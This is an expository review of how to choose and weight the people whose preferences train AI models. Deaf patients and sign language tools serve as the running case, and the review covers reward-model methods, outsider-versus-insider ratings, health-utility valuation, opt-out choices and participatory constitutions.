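In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) trained a model on 57,750 comparisons from PRISM, weighting each participant by their chance of being drawn by lot for a 145-person panel that matched the American adult population on seven characteristics. They trained another model on only the 5,737 comparisons from one such panel. An AI judge ranked the models' answers by how well they followed 75 principles that a representative group of about 1,000 Americans had helped to write. The weighted model beat a model trained on the unweighted comparisons 52.0% of the time, barely above chance. The panel's model beat it 61.8% of the time, despite using only a tenth of the comparisons.

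Neither method would have corrected a shortage of deaf annotators, because disability was not one of the seven characteristics. The test also measured agreement with the general public's principles, so it doesn't show whether any small group was better off. Sana and colleagues note that public preference datasets rarely include as much demographic information as PRISM.

Weighting can even harm the group it is supposed to help. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) studied ordinary classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories. When the cases a classifier should catch were more common in a minority group than in the majority, reweighting the training data raised the share of those cases it missed in the minority group by 3.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so a developer who checked only that figure would not have noticed the harm. Reward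 models work differently, but developers who use weights should check the results for each group separately.

### Separate reward models and modeling disagreement

Giving a group its own reward model keeps everyone else's choices from outweighing the group's. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) found that a single reward model failed to capture a minority's preferences. It proposed training a reward model for each group, then improving the language model for whichever group was worst off. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this approach. In the hospital example, a reward model for deaf patients would score asking the patient 2.20 points higher than the alternative.

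But a small group's reward model is trained on less data. If only 20 deaf patients judge the two outputs and two of them choose A, the true share of deaf patients who prefer A could be from about 3% to 30%. They clearly prefer B, but the difference in reward between the two outputs could be from 0.8 to 3.5.

The researchers who worked with the three disability organizations had more data on each group's preferences. They trained a separate grader for each group on about 300 images that the group's leader had rated from 1 to 5. On new images, the graders' agreement with the leaders was 0.22, 0.35 and 0.50, significantly better than the untrained grader's. They also agreed with the leaders more than the best existing measure of image quality did, but those differences could have been due to chance. When used as filters, the trained graders let through 20–50% of the poorly rated images, while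 the untrained grader let through 95–100%. The trained graders also rejected 10–31% of the good images.

Judging by these numbers, even a small organization could supply enough ratings to be useful. The drawback is that one person speaks for the whole community. The leaders had consulted their members first, but a different leader might have given different ratings. When the leader of the organization for people with vision impairments rated some images again, the two sets of ratings agreed only moderately (0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

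A developer would also have to decide when to use each reward model. Personalized fine-tuning, the subject of *PRISM-X* (2026), adapts a model to its user, which could help a deaf person who asks a chatbot for advice. But in the hospital example the user is the manager, and a model adapted to her preferences might recommend the screen even more strongly.

Developers can also model the disagreement. A pooled share of 68.8% could mean that everyone leans moderately toward A, or that a large group likes it and a small one strongly dislikes it. Both produce the same reward gap of 0.79. To tell them apart, a developer has to keep each judgment and know which annotator made it. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues for preserving such differences, and for supplementing pairwise comparisons, which can hide them, with ratings.

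*When Preferences Diverge* (2025) takes nearly the opposite view, treating minority labels as harmful when training image generators and reducing their influence. This makes sense if the unusual labels are careless clicks, but if they come from deaf patients judging advice about deaf patients, it would discount some of the best-informed judgments in the dataset.

Mukherjee and colleagues learned common features from everyone's choices and used each group's own choices only to estimate how much those features mattered to that group. When the minority supplied 1% of the data, this raised its score on film reviews from 0.590 to 0.687, a larger gain than separate reward models achieved when the minority grew to 20%. The method also helped with mathematics problems when the minority was small, but did worse than separate models when the minority supplied 15% or 20% of the data. It can only borrow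 what the groups have in common, so if deaf patients care about something that other annotators never consider, the majority's data won't reveal it.

### When a general pool is good enough

A general pool of raters is cheaper and easier to manage. Ouyang and colleagues kept their team small to communicate closely with the contractors, which probably made the labels more consistent. Recruiting a separate pool for every group a chatbot might affect would be impossible, because almost any answer affects somebody.

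People from different backgrounds also often agree. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 people made about 23,000 judgments about which of two actions was better in a given situation. Their tendency to favor actions that showed a particular trait was consistent across every demographic group recorded. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on the choices of four-fifths of their contractors. The models predicted the remaining fifth's choices 69.6% of the time, only slightly below the 72.4% for the contractors they were trained on. But these contractors had all passed the same screening for agreement with the researchers, so the result is weak evidence about people with very different experiences.

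Other people's interests count too. Advice on communicating with deaf patients has to be practical for nurses, and a hospital that books an interpreter for one appointment may have none for the next. Deaf patients' needs also differ. Many people who lose their hearing late in life don't sign, and a pool of raters of whom all sign might overlook their need for captions. No pool can satisfy everyone. In PRISM's American sample, even the most popular model was a participant's first choice at most 45% of the time.

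A general pool of annotators works well when they can judge an answer by reading it and would be affected by the consequences themselves. Most people can tell whether a summary is clear or a recipe is easy to follow. They are less qualified to judge whether a remote interpreter is good enough for a deaf patient in pain, and they don't risk misunderstanding their own diagnosis if they judge wrongly.

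A general pool of annotators is also good enough if the affected users would have made the same choices, but a developer has to ask some of those users to find out. A small sample can be enough when the difference is large. In the hospital example, about five of 50 deaf patients would choose the screen, compared with 35 of 50 other annotators. Detecting a difference of a few percentage points would take many more people.

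## How outsiders' judgments differ from those of the people affected

Researchers can check whether a general pool of annotators is good enough by having affected people and outsiders judge the same thing. Quandt and colleagues did this with signing avatars. Other researchers have compared the two groups' judgments of hurtful comments, survey questions and health conditions. Most of this work concerns disabled people or patients. Many deaf signers don't consider themselves disabled or patients, so the results are only a rough guide to how deaf and hearing people would differ.

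### Rating ableist comments

In 2023, soon after chatbots became popular, Vinitha Gadiraju and colleagues held focus groups in which disabled participants found the chatbots' answers subtly offensive and reductive, according to *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026). *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026) describes a study in which other researchers gave ChatGPT two résumés that differed only in whether they mentioned disability. ChatGPT often overpraised the résumé that mentioned it while playing down the candidate's experience.

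Focus groups can show what offends disabled people, but not whether other people would notice it. *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha, 2024) compared how disabled and non-disabled people rated 200 comments, mostly from social media. Of these, 175 were ableist, meaning they expressed prejudice or condescension toward disabled people, and 25 were not. The 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled participants each rated up to ten comments for toxicity (roughly, rudeness or disrespect) and ableism on 10-point scales. Four language models rated every comment on the same scales. Three toxicity classifiers, programs that websites use to detect abusive posts, rated only toxicity.

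| Average score out of 10 | Toxicity, ableist comments | Ableism, ableist comments | Ableism, other comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.07 | 7.15 | 2.23 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.01 | 6.19 | 2.25 |
| Llama 3.1 | 6.91 | 7.34 | 3.21 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.50 | 8.23 | 3.62 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.28 | 7.73 | 2.61 |
| Gemini Flash | 5.32 | 5.49 | 1.78 |
| OpenAI classifier | 4.03 | – | – |
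| Azure classifier | 3.39 | – | – |
| Perspective classifier | 3.34 | – | – |

Disabled people scored the ableist comments about one point higher than non-disabled people did. The two groups gave the other comments almost identical scores, so disabled people weren't harsher raters in general. But the researchers had found many of the ableist comments by searching for posts in which disabled people called something ableist, so the collection probably contains more comments that disabled people object to and others overlook than a random sample would.

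Of the four language models, Gemini had the average toxicity score furthest from disabled people's, but its ranking of the ableist comments was the closest to theirs, with a correlation of 0.51 (1 would mean the same order). GPT-4's ranking was the least similar, at 0.36. A developer could correct Gemini's average by adding 1.75 points to every score, but adding a constant to GPT-4's scores would not change its ranking. The ranking matters more for a reward model trained on pairwise comparisons.

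The gaps were largest for comments that sounded friendly. Disabled people rated the toxicity of "You should consider it a gift, autism makes you smart" at 9.67, while GPT-4 rated it at 3.80. They rated a compliment on a blind person's fashion sense at 8.40, while Gemini rated it at 2.60. A chatbot advising a clinic's receptionist is more likely to make a friendly-sounding assumption about a deaf patient than to insult her, so underrating the toxicity of such comments matters more than failing to recognize slurs would.

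Some models also made the opposite mistake and overrated ableism. A comment pointing out that a word for people with dwarfism is a slur got an ableism score of 6.6 from Claude and 6.0 from Llama, but 1.33 from disabled people. A website that relied on these scores might remove posts by the people it meant to protect.

Scores for single comments are uncertain because the study's 1,300 human toxicity ratings come to only six or seven per comment. Only the human raters received definitions of toxicity and ableism, which could explain part of the difference between their ratings and the models'. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

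Another 40 disabled people read the models' explanations of why comments were ableist. They appreciated that the models recognized common forms of ableism, but found many explanations vague, mistaken or condescending. One comment claimed that blind people can't have migraines triggered by light. Claude answered that this misunderstood disability and treated disabilities as mutually exclusive. A disabled participant identified the actual error, which was overlooking that many blind people have some sight.

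Disabled people were sometimes more forgiving than the models. When a commenter prayed for God to take away someone's wheelchair, Gemini called the comment extremely malicious. A disabled participant thought that people who say this may not realize that someone can need a wheelchair permanently. Participants wanted explanations that would teach the commenter. Several of their remarks mention "AI", so they evidently knew that AI had written the explanations, which may have made the text seem colder. They also didn't compare these explanations with ones written by people.

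Phutane and colleagues asked people to explain why a comment was or was not ableist. *Disability Across Cultures* (2025), a later audit of Western and Indian models, asked both people and models "Why is this comment ableist?" Recruiting the right people doesn't help much if they are asked a leading question like this. Someone who saw nothing wrong with a comment could give it a low score but then had to explain a prejudice she hadn't found.

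### Models that answer as members of a group

A developer who can't recruit enough deaf annotators might tell a language model to answer as a deaf patient. Companies already sell simulated participants for product research. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, tested whether simulated answers resemble what members of a group say about themselves or what outsiders imagine they would say.

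Researchers recruited 3,200 people in the United States to cover 16 identities, including women, Black men, Generation Z and people with impaired vision. Members of a group answered questions as themselves, and outsiders answered as they thought a member would. Four language models answered the same questions in the role of a member. The researchers analyzed 100 free-text answers from each source.

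To compare them, the team used software that converts a text into a long list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings end up close together. For every answer from a model, they found the nearest answer by a member and the nearest by an outsider, and measured both distances. They then calculated:

t = (Dm − Do)/√(sm²/100 + so²/100)

Dm is the average distance from the model's answers to the nearest member's answer, and Do is the average distance to the nearest outsider's. Their standard deviations are sm and so. A positive t means that the model's answers were closer to the outsiders'. For instance, if Dm were 0.30, Do were 0.25 and both standard deviations were 0.10, t would be about 3.5, which would rarely happen by chance.

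The team repeated the comparison with five other measures of similarity, for a total of 24 tests across the four models. On a question about what life is like for a member of the group, the simulated person with impaired vision answered significantly more like outsiders than like people with impaired vision in 18 of the 24 tests. The figure was 16 for non-binary people and 23 for white people, so the problem isn't limited to minorities. On two questions where identity might matter less, such as opinions on immigration, the result for impaired vision was the same in 27 of 48 tests. The tests overlap because they reuse the same answers, and they show only which group a model was closer to, not how far it was from either.

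When GPT-4 was prompted to discuss immigration as a person with impaired vision, its answer mentioned being unable to fully see pictures of crowds at the border. A sighted person might well assume that blindness affects every opinion a blind person holds. But the study's category also included color-blind people, so part of the gap between outsiders' answers and those of the people affected may come from models and outsiders equating impaired vision with blindness.

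Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the training text. Writers rarely state their identity, and text that mentions a blind person is often written by sighted people. A model therefore learns much of what tends to follow "blind person" from sighted writers. The same presumably happens with "deaf patient", although the study did not include deaf people.

The models also made groups seem more uniform than they are, because they are trained to produce likely text, and a minority view within a group is less likely. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choice more random, produced more varied answers but didn't solve the problem, because random variety isn't the same as real disagreement between, say, deaf people who grew up signing and people who lost their hearing at 70. Giving the model a name typical of a group instead of the group's label brought some answers closer to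 members' own, but a name doesn't show that someone is deaf.

The team found no such bias toward outsiders in tasks such as labeling toxic text, but it tried those tasks only with race and gender. The result may not extend to simulated disabled annotators, because Phutane and colleagues found that disabled and non-disabled people label text about disability differently.

Wang and colleagues tested models from 2023 and made no claims about models trained in other ways. But a similar gap appeared in 2026 between an untrained AI grader and the leaders of three disability organizations. Wang and colleagues accept simulated participants for some purposes, such as testing a study before people take part or sparing people from distressing material. A developer could use simulated participants to find confusing questions in a survey, then give the corrected survey to deaf people.

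### How patients and the public value health conditions

Health economists have long disagreed about whose judgments to use when valuing patients' health, because these values influence which treatments a health system pays for. Many systems count benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). Brazier (2005), in *Evaluating the "Disability Paradox" in Conjunction with Resource Allocation*, explains that a patient's QALYs are the years she can expect to live multiplied by a value for her health. Full health is 1 and death is 0, so ten years at 0.6 make six QALYs.

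One way to find the value is the time trade-off, in which an interviewer asks how many years in full health would be as good as, for example, ten years with a condition. If the answer is six, the value is 0.6. The people who answer usually don't have the condition. For England, Devlin, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Valuing health‐related quality of life*, calculated values for 3,125 combinations of health problems from the answers of 996 randomly selected members of the public. Each person completed ten time trade-offs and made seven choices between health states.

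In *Health Utilities of Bilateral Severe-to-Profound Hearing Loss with Assistive Devices*, 37 health care professionals used the time trade-off to value severe-to-profound deafness in children. The average was 0.60 without a device and 0.90 with two cochlear implants. When the same professionals used a simple rating scale, the averages were 0.31 and 0.82, so the method also made a large difference. The conditions differed only in the device, so the study gave no separate value for a deaf child growing up with a sign language.

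Other studies have produced similarly bleak numbers. In *Validation and Preference-Based Scoring of the York Binaural Hearing-Related Quality of Life*, 155 young adults valued 27 descriptions of hearing difficulty at between 0.43 and 0.99, and 21 of the adults considered at least one description worse than death. *Hearing Loss Prevalence, Years Lived With Disability, and Hearing Aid Use* reports scores from the Global Burden of Disease study, which instead gives higher numbers to worse health. Severe hearing loss with ringing in the ears scores 0.267, more than half the 0.451 for terminal liver cancer.

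Brazier notes that some deaf people value their own condition as highly as hearing people value theirs. But researchers who ask people with hearing loss don't always get a high number, because the answer depends on whom they ask. *The cost-effectiveness of unilateral cochlear implantation in the Finnish health care* used a value of 0.450 before an implant and an increase of 0.210 after it. The increase came from 38 Swedish adults who had lost their hearing after learning to speak. Unlike people who grew up signing, they had lost a means of communication they relied on.

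Brazier summarizes three kinds of explanation that Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson proposed for such gaps in 2003. First, descriptions of a condition are incomplete, and the public focuses on what patients lose and ignores the parts of life the condition doesn't affect. Second, patients may come to use the rating scale differently, so that an 8 no longer means what it did before they fell ill. Third, patients adapt, and healthy people fail to predict how much they would adapt.

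Evidence supports the third explanation. In research by Ubel and others, members of the public gave paraplegia a significantly higher value after an exercise that encouraged them to think about their own ability to adapt. *Comparison of General Population, Patient, and Carer Utility Values* describes a meta-analysis in which patients and the public gave almost identical values to hypothetical conditions overall, but patients gave higher values than the public when patients rated their own health and the public rated a description. Having an illness evidently doesn't make someone much better at judging other illnesses from a description.

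Outsiders sometimes rate a condition as less harmful than the people who have it do. Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues (2005), in *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy*, found that patients with pain gave life with pain a lower value than other people did. The researchers had expected outsiders to underestimate the harm of conditions with no clear outward sign. A developer therefore can't correct a general pool's ratings by assuming that the errors always run in the same direction.

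The choice of values has awkward consequences either way. Suppose a treatment would give a deaf patient ten more years of life. At a value of 0.60, it would produce six QALYs, compared with ten for a hearing patient in full health, so saving the deaf patient would look less worthwhile. If deaf people's own value were 1, the two patients would count equally. But restoring hearing would then produce no QALYs, whereas by the professionals' figures two implants would produce three over ten years. At a value of 1, better interpreting would also produce no QALYs unless it improved deaf people's health in some other way.

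*Translation, validity and reliability of the British Sign Language (BSL) version*, a paper on the questionnaire used in England, reports that deaf signers have poorer physical and mental health than hearing people, mainly because of communication difficulties and a lack of health care and information in their language. A hearing person who imagines being deaf may blame deafness itself for problems that a clinic could fix by booking an interpreter.

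Health systems differ on whether the public or patients should judge how bad a health condition is. Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues (2020), in *Whom should we ask?*, reviewed 82 articles on the question. England's health technology agency recommends using the public's values, while Sweden's prefers those of people with the condition. Supporters of public values argue that taxpayers should decide how to spend their money and that patients have an interest in the result. Supporters of patients' values argue mainly that patients know what the condition is like. Brazier discusses a compromise proposed by Menzel and colleagues, in which the public still values the condition but first learns in detail how patients experience it.

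### Do people just get used to disadvantage?

Adaptation can also be a reason to discount patients' judgments. If people with few options learn to want less, their satisfaction may show only that they have lowered their expectations. Philosophers call preferences formed this way adaptive. In the version associated with Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, a preference is adaptive if it arose because someone's options were limited and what she prefers is worse than what she could otherwise have had. The standard example is a slave who says he is happy. On this view, a deaf person who says she is glad to be deaf might feel that way only because she has adapted to a loss.

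Some evidence from medicine fits the objection. *Measuring Health-State Utility via Cured Patients* reports that people living with a colostomy (an opening in the abdomen through which waste leaves the body) value that life more highly than people who have had theirs reversed. One might trust the former patients more because they have lived both ways, but they could also be misremembering, or judging the past by how much better they feel now.

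Brazier reports that Menzel and colleagues distinguish between ways of adapting to a health condition. A patient may develop new skills, take up different activities or change her goals, any of which can improve her life. She may also deny her condition or forget what full health was like, which gives more reason to doubt her rating. A high rating alone doesn't show how she adapted.

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes answers the objection in *The Minority Body* (2016), a book about physical disability. She argues that disability doesn't by itself make a life better or worse, and she relies heavily on disabled people who say they value being disabled. She gives three reasons not to dismiss them as merely adapted:

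- Everyone's body limits their options. Men can't become pregnant, but nobody concludes that a man who is content with this has an adaptive preference.
- To call a preference adaptive, a critic must already assume that being disabled is worse, which is the point in dispute.
- To disbelieve people because they belong to a stigmatized group is a "testimonial injustice", a term Barnes takes from the philosopher Miranda Fricker.

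Barnes accepts in *Precis of The Minority Body* that some things about disability would be harmful even in a much more inclusive society. In *Replies to Commentaries*, Barnes (2020) adds that it "would be a disaster" to treat poor health as a mere difference in the same way. Her argument therefore supports a deaf person who values being deaf, but it doesn't justify accepting deaf signers' poorer health as just another way of living.

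In a largely admiring review of the book, Stephen Campbell and Joseph Stramondo point out a weakness in Barnes's second reply. If critics may not assume that disabled people's preferences are adaptive, Barnes may not assume that they aren't, because both assumptions depend on whether being disabled is worse than not being disabled. The testimony might then support neither side.

Marsh (2019), in *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ... " Reasoning?*, also doubts the first reply, because a skeptic who thinks deafness is a disadvantage and being male is not can apply the idea of adaptive preferences only to deafness. But Marsh argues that the mental processes that help disabled people adapt are common to everyone. Non-disabled people also get used to illness, failure and loss, so anyone who dismisses a deaf person's happiness as adaptation should be just as suspicious of her own.

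Marsh also argues from moral risk. Disbelieving someone who is right about her own life hurts and disrespects her, so a skeptic has reason to listen more carefully when the evidence is unclear. This is a reason for care, not evidence that the testimony is true. Too much optimism is also risky, because officials might use it to justify spending less on accommodations.

### When to take people's word for it

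How much a person's testimony can establish depends on its subject. Marsh imagines a deaf woman called Anita. If Anita says she is happy and values being deaf, she knows this better than any hearing stranger. But if she was born deaf and says she would have been no happier as a hearing person, she is comparing her life with one she has never lived. A hearing man who is sure he would be miserable if he were deaf is making the same kind of comparison.

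Claims about a whole group need evidence from many people, because testimony is mixed. Marsh quotes Ellen Painter Dollar, whose condition makes her bones break easily, as saying that she doesn't hate her life but does hate her disability. A single deaf adviser, whether enthusiastic or angry, can't establish whether deaf people in general want an avatar.

A developer should take a deaf patient's word for whether she finds an answer demeaning, wants an interpreter in the room or is willing to sign in front of a camera. No accuracy test could show that she is wrong about these. But she can't tell whether a machine left out part of what the doctor said, since she has only the machine's version. Someone has to compare the translation with the original and check what she understood.

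Deaf people can also be outsiders to a technology. A deaf person who is asked about an automatic interpreter that doesn't exist yet may misjudge how she would react to it, much as hearing people may misjudge what being deaf is like. Her answer is good evidence of her current hopes and fears, but not of whether the tool would suit her.

Researchers can test whether people have adapted their preferences to poor options by offering them better ones. The text telephone was an unplanned test of this kind, because demand grew once there were more people to call. If a patient says she is satisfied with remote interpreting, a hospital could offer her in-person interpreters for several appointments and then ask again. Low expectations are a poor explanation for her answer if she prefers remote interpreting even then, but if she changes her mind, her first answer mostly reflected what the hospital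 had been offering.

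## Letting affected people set the questions

A hospital learns more about a deaf patient's preferences by letting her try several kinds of interpreting than by asking only whether she is satisfied with on-screen interpreting. But someone still has to choose which kinds to offer. Developers who collect preferences for AI have the same problem. Even if they hired only deaf signers as annotators, they could still learn little about what deaf people want, because someone else wrote the answers the annotators compare.

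### Choosing between two gloves

Suppose 100 deaf signers compare two translation gloves and 70 prefer the lighter one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the two scores is ln(0.70/0.30), or about 0.85. The choices determine this gap but not the scores themselves. If A is the lighter glove, B is the heavier one and c is any number, adding c to both scores leaves the gap unchanged:

(rA + c) − (rB + c) = rA − rB

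*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains that such scores are identifiable only up to an additive constant, which means the data can show how far apart two options are but not whether people want either one. Signers who would gladly own either glove could produce the same data as signers who would never wear one. A chatbot trained on these choices would learn to recommend the lighter glove in both cases.

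The constant can also differ between prompts, according to *From Approximation to Emergence*. A reward model might therefore give high scores to answers about gloves and low scores to answers about captions, even if signers like captions and dislike gloves.

Adding "no glove" to the option set solves part of the problem. If "no glove" has a score of 0, a negative score for a glove now means that most people would rather go without it. Suppose 90 of the 100 signers would rather have no glove than the lighter one. The lighter glove then gets −2.20 and the heavier one −3.04, and the formula predicts that about 95% of signers would refuse the heavier glove.

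But the new option has to be compared with the old ones. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that scores are comparable only between items connected by similar comparisons, so comparing poems only with poems can't show whether people prefer a poem to a piece of code. Likewise, a thousand comparisons between gloves and a thousand between phone apps would not show that signers prefer apps. Tran and colleagues learned this by asking 32 people about each device separately. If developers compare only translation tools, they won't discover that some signers would rather have an alternative that *Cripping AI* suggests, such as a sign language dictionary or wiki.

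A forced choice may not express a preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators sometimes answer without having one, and the usual training procedure cannot detect this. A signer who would never wear a glove may pick one just to get to the next question.

### What a "neither" answer adds

In *The Effect of Including an Opt-Out Option in Discrete Choice Experiments*, Veldwijk, Lambooij and colleagues (2014) tested what happens when people can decline both options. They asked 781 Dutch patients with type 2 diabetes to make nine choices between two imaginary diet and exercise programs, and nine more in which they could also answer "none".

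When patients could decline, 54% on average chose a program, and about a fifth declined every time. The relative importance patients gave to a program's features was the same whether or not they could decline, although the amount they would pay for a particular exercise schedule differed. A planner with only the forced choices could therefore have designed a reasonable program without knowing that nearly half of the patients didn't want to join.

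For some purposes, letting people reject every option changes the results little. *Blood Donors' Preferences Toward Incentives for Donation in China* found no significant difference between the preferences estimated from forced and unforced choices. If a team already knows that people want a product, it can probably use forced choices to settle the details.

A "none" answer can also be hard to interpret. In the Dutch study, less educated patients chose it more often, and so did patients who saw it in the first half of the questionnaire. Some may have disliked the programs, while others may have wanted to avoid a difficult question. Deaf people who struggle with written English might also choose "neither" to avoid a difficult question, so a signed version would matter as much here as in other surveys.

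Researchers can reduce the problem by asking two questions. People first choose between two options, then say whether they would take their choice or nothing. *Methodology to derive preference for health screening programmes using discrete choice experiments*, a review, recommends this "dual response" design because people have to consider the options before they can opt out. *Preferences and Willingness to Pay for Health App Assessments* used it to ask people which of two assessments they would recommend to their organization, then whether they would recommend any assessment at all. A glove maker could ask signers both questions, then invite them to describe what they would rather have.

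Some recent tests of sign language AI don't allow people to reject every option. In *SeRV* (2026), five professional ASL signers saw an English text with three avatars and had to pick the avatar that best conveyed the text's meaning. An avatar could win even if the signer found all three hard to follow. In *SignGPT* (2026), by contrast, 12 deaf ASL users rated each of two signed responses separately, so both could get low marks.

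On Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing chatbots, visitors write a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and choose the better answer, a tie or "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports that 17.0% of about 1.8 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 were "both are bad". A developer who trained a reward model only on the votes that picked a winner would lose about 300,000 judgments that neither answer was good enough.

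But the meaning of "bad" changes over time. Chen and colleagues found that, for 14 pairs of models whose versions had not changed and that people judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. In 2024, voters who picked a winner chose the stronger model about as often at the end of the data as at the beginning. The rise also appeared when the researchers tracked individual voters, although they identified voters by network address, which several people can share. Voters had probably become harder to satisfy as better models appeared.

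A team that asks signers every year whether a translation app is acceptable could therefore see approval fall even if the app stayed the same. Chen and colleagues suggest including old, unchanged models in every round. When they used other models' results to correct for the general trend, the average monthly rise in "both are bad" votes shrank from 1.40 percentage points to 0.19.

Professional annotators may have less freedom to reject both answers than visitors to a website. Under the instructions for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public preference dataset, annotators could select "Neither response is valid" only for egregious failures. If both answers followed the prompt without a critical error, annotators had to choose between them. Two answers that advised a clinic to communicate with deaf patients in writing would probably have met that standard.

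### When all the answers are alike

Even people who like one of the answers may have preferred something that wasn't offered. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* gives the example of someone who can choose an apple or a banana but would rather have a mamey, a tropical fruit. Language models tend to produce similar answers, so the one a person wants is more likely to be missing.

Researchers at Meta surveyed 15,000 people in five countries. Each person picked one of four answers to each of 20 everyday prompts. Three answers reflected different values, such as a religious or a secular response to someone struggling with a loss, and the fourth was a model's ordinary answer. The values people preferred varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 models. In English, the models almost always favored secular values and personal autonomy over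 tradition and security, and their answers matched only 41% of people's preferences.

This matters for training because developers usually have models write the candidate answers. When the researchers had a model write four answers independently, on average only 15% of the sets included an answer that reflected traditional values. Making the models' word choice more random didn't reliably help. When they instead told a model to write four responses at once "that represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely.

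When the researchers trained models on both kinds of answers, standard methods struggled to learn preferences for particular values from the ordinary answers in PRISM, whose raters were unusually diverse. The same methods did much better with varied answers from a single model. An AI judge assessed the values in the answers. It was right 80–91% of the time when the researchers checked it, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference between 15% and 60% is too large for these errors to explain easily.

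Meta used the method to build the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons from people in five countries. People explained their choice in 44% of cases, and they could use the explanation to mention what was missing. But the model still writes the options, so one that has learned little about deaf life could produce four quite different pieces of advice for a hospital and omit the one deaf patients would have suggested.

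### Pairing signers with engineers

Saki Imai, who led the global survey of deaf people's views, told Northeastern University that the deaf community should decide what counts as success. That means involving deaf people before there is anything to rate. Kamikubo, Glasser and colleagues tried this with a research team of deaf and hearing people in *Exploring Collaboration to Center the Deaf Community in Sign Language AI* (2025).

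They first surveyed 35 machine-learning practitioners, 19 of whom had worked on sign languages, and ten deaf or hard-of-hearing ASL signers. The practitioners' most popular research topic was understanding ASL grammar and vocabulary, chosen by 57% of them but only one signer. Nine of the signers wanted researchers to work on real-time translation from signing into speech or text. Glove makers had promised the same thing, so these signers didn't object to the goal. But ten people are too few to establish what deaf Americans want, and they too were choosing from a list the researchers had written.

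For the second part of the study, the team paired eight deaf or hard-of-hearing ASL experts with eight machine-learning experts for two-hour video sessions. Each pair imagined starting a sign language AI project together and wrote down questions to discuss, without having to answer them. Participants then voted for one of their own questions and one of their partner's, and the facilitators voted too.

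The pairs produced 150 questions. Six of the eight ASL experts asked about the reason for the project, for instance "Why are we doing this?", compared with three of the machine-learning experts. Four ASL experts and one machine-learning expert raised benefits or ethics. One ASL expert asked whether deaf users would have to pay, and another asked who should regulate the system in the long term. The machine-learning experts asked more about the exact task and where people would use the technology, though one also asked, "Why do we need AI for this?"

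The participants set the agenda within a project that the researchers had already defined as sign language AI. The team didn't build a model, so the study shows how the two groups' questions differed but not whether asking those questions leads to better technology. Participants also had to write in English, which obscured what some of them meant. One ASL expert asked whether a project should focus on people, on what the technology does or on how to present it to the community, but the written version was "Is it the people, function, or exposure?" The researchers recovered the meaning from the video and couldn't have done so from the written notes alone.

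### Rules from focus groups

Other researchers have asked people to help decide how a chatbot should behave. For *STELA*, a Google DeepMind project, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) held eight focus groups with 44 Americans. Each focus group consisted of women, or of Latino, African American or Southeast Asian participants. The researchers chose these populations partly because they have historically been marginalized.

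The researchers chose harmful speech as the subject. Experts suggested themes, a model generated conversations on them, and the researchers picked ambiguous examples. In one, a chatbot told a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia that five years in industry made the engineer ineligible for a scholarship. A participant thought the chatbot should have admitted it couldn't tell and directed the engineer to someone who could. Participants rated each conversation, discussed it and rated it again. In the first session with each community, the moderator also asked what themes were missing, and the researchers used the answers to prepare the second session.

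The researchers turned the participants' comments into 38 rules and asked outside experts to check that the wording was faithful. They compared these rules with those developers had written for three models. In their classification, impartiality accounted for 21% of the participants' rules but at most 4% of any developer's. Avoiding harm accounted for 11% of the participants' rules and between 31% and 73% of the developers'. The comparison depends on how the researchers sorted the rules and which conversations they selected.

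Bergman and colleagues did not train a model on the rules, so nobody knows whether chatbots that followed them would treat these communities better. They also acknowledge that the process was not fully participatory, because participants did not propose rules themselves or control the material.

### Rules from a public vote

In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues at Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, trained a model using a constitution, a written list of principles that an AI model uses to judge answers. About 1,000 American adults proposed principles for the constitution and voted on one another's proposals. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, but excluded people who had never heard of generative AI.

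Participants could write their own proposals, so they had more control than the STELA groups. But the researchers still supplied 21 opening statements and removed proposals that were duplicates, offensive, unclear or irrelevant, leaving 275 of 1,127 statements. They rejected as irrelevant a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity, because training on a constitution could not give the model that ability. A deaf participant could therefore have asked for a chatbot that respects sign languages, but a proposal that hospitals keep their interpreters would have been out of scope.

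To choose among the proposed statements, the researchers sorted participants into two opinion groups by how they had voted. They then scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. If 98% of one group and 60% of the other agreed, the score was 0.98 × 0.60, or about 0.59. The cutoff was 0.723, so this statement would have failed despite majority support in both groups. The researchers set the cutoff to produce 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution.

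This formula protects a minority only if the voting patterns reveal it as a group. Suppose 20 deaf people belonged to an opinion group of 500. Even if all 20 rejected a statement that everyone else liked, they would lower the group's agreement by only four percentage points. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) criticizes such a process more generally as a kind of majority rule.

The researchers trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. Only the public constitution had a principle about being accessible and adaptable to people with disabilities. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias in all nine categories of a test of whether models fall back on stereotypes when a question gives too little information, with a comparatively large improvement for disability. The two models did about equally well at language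 and mathematics, and human raters found them similarly helpful.

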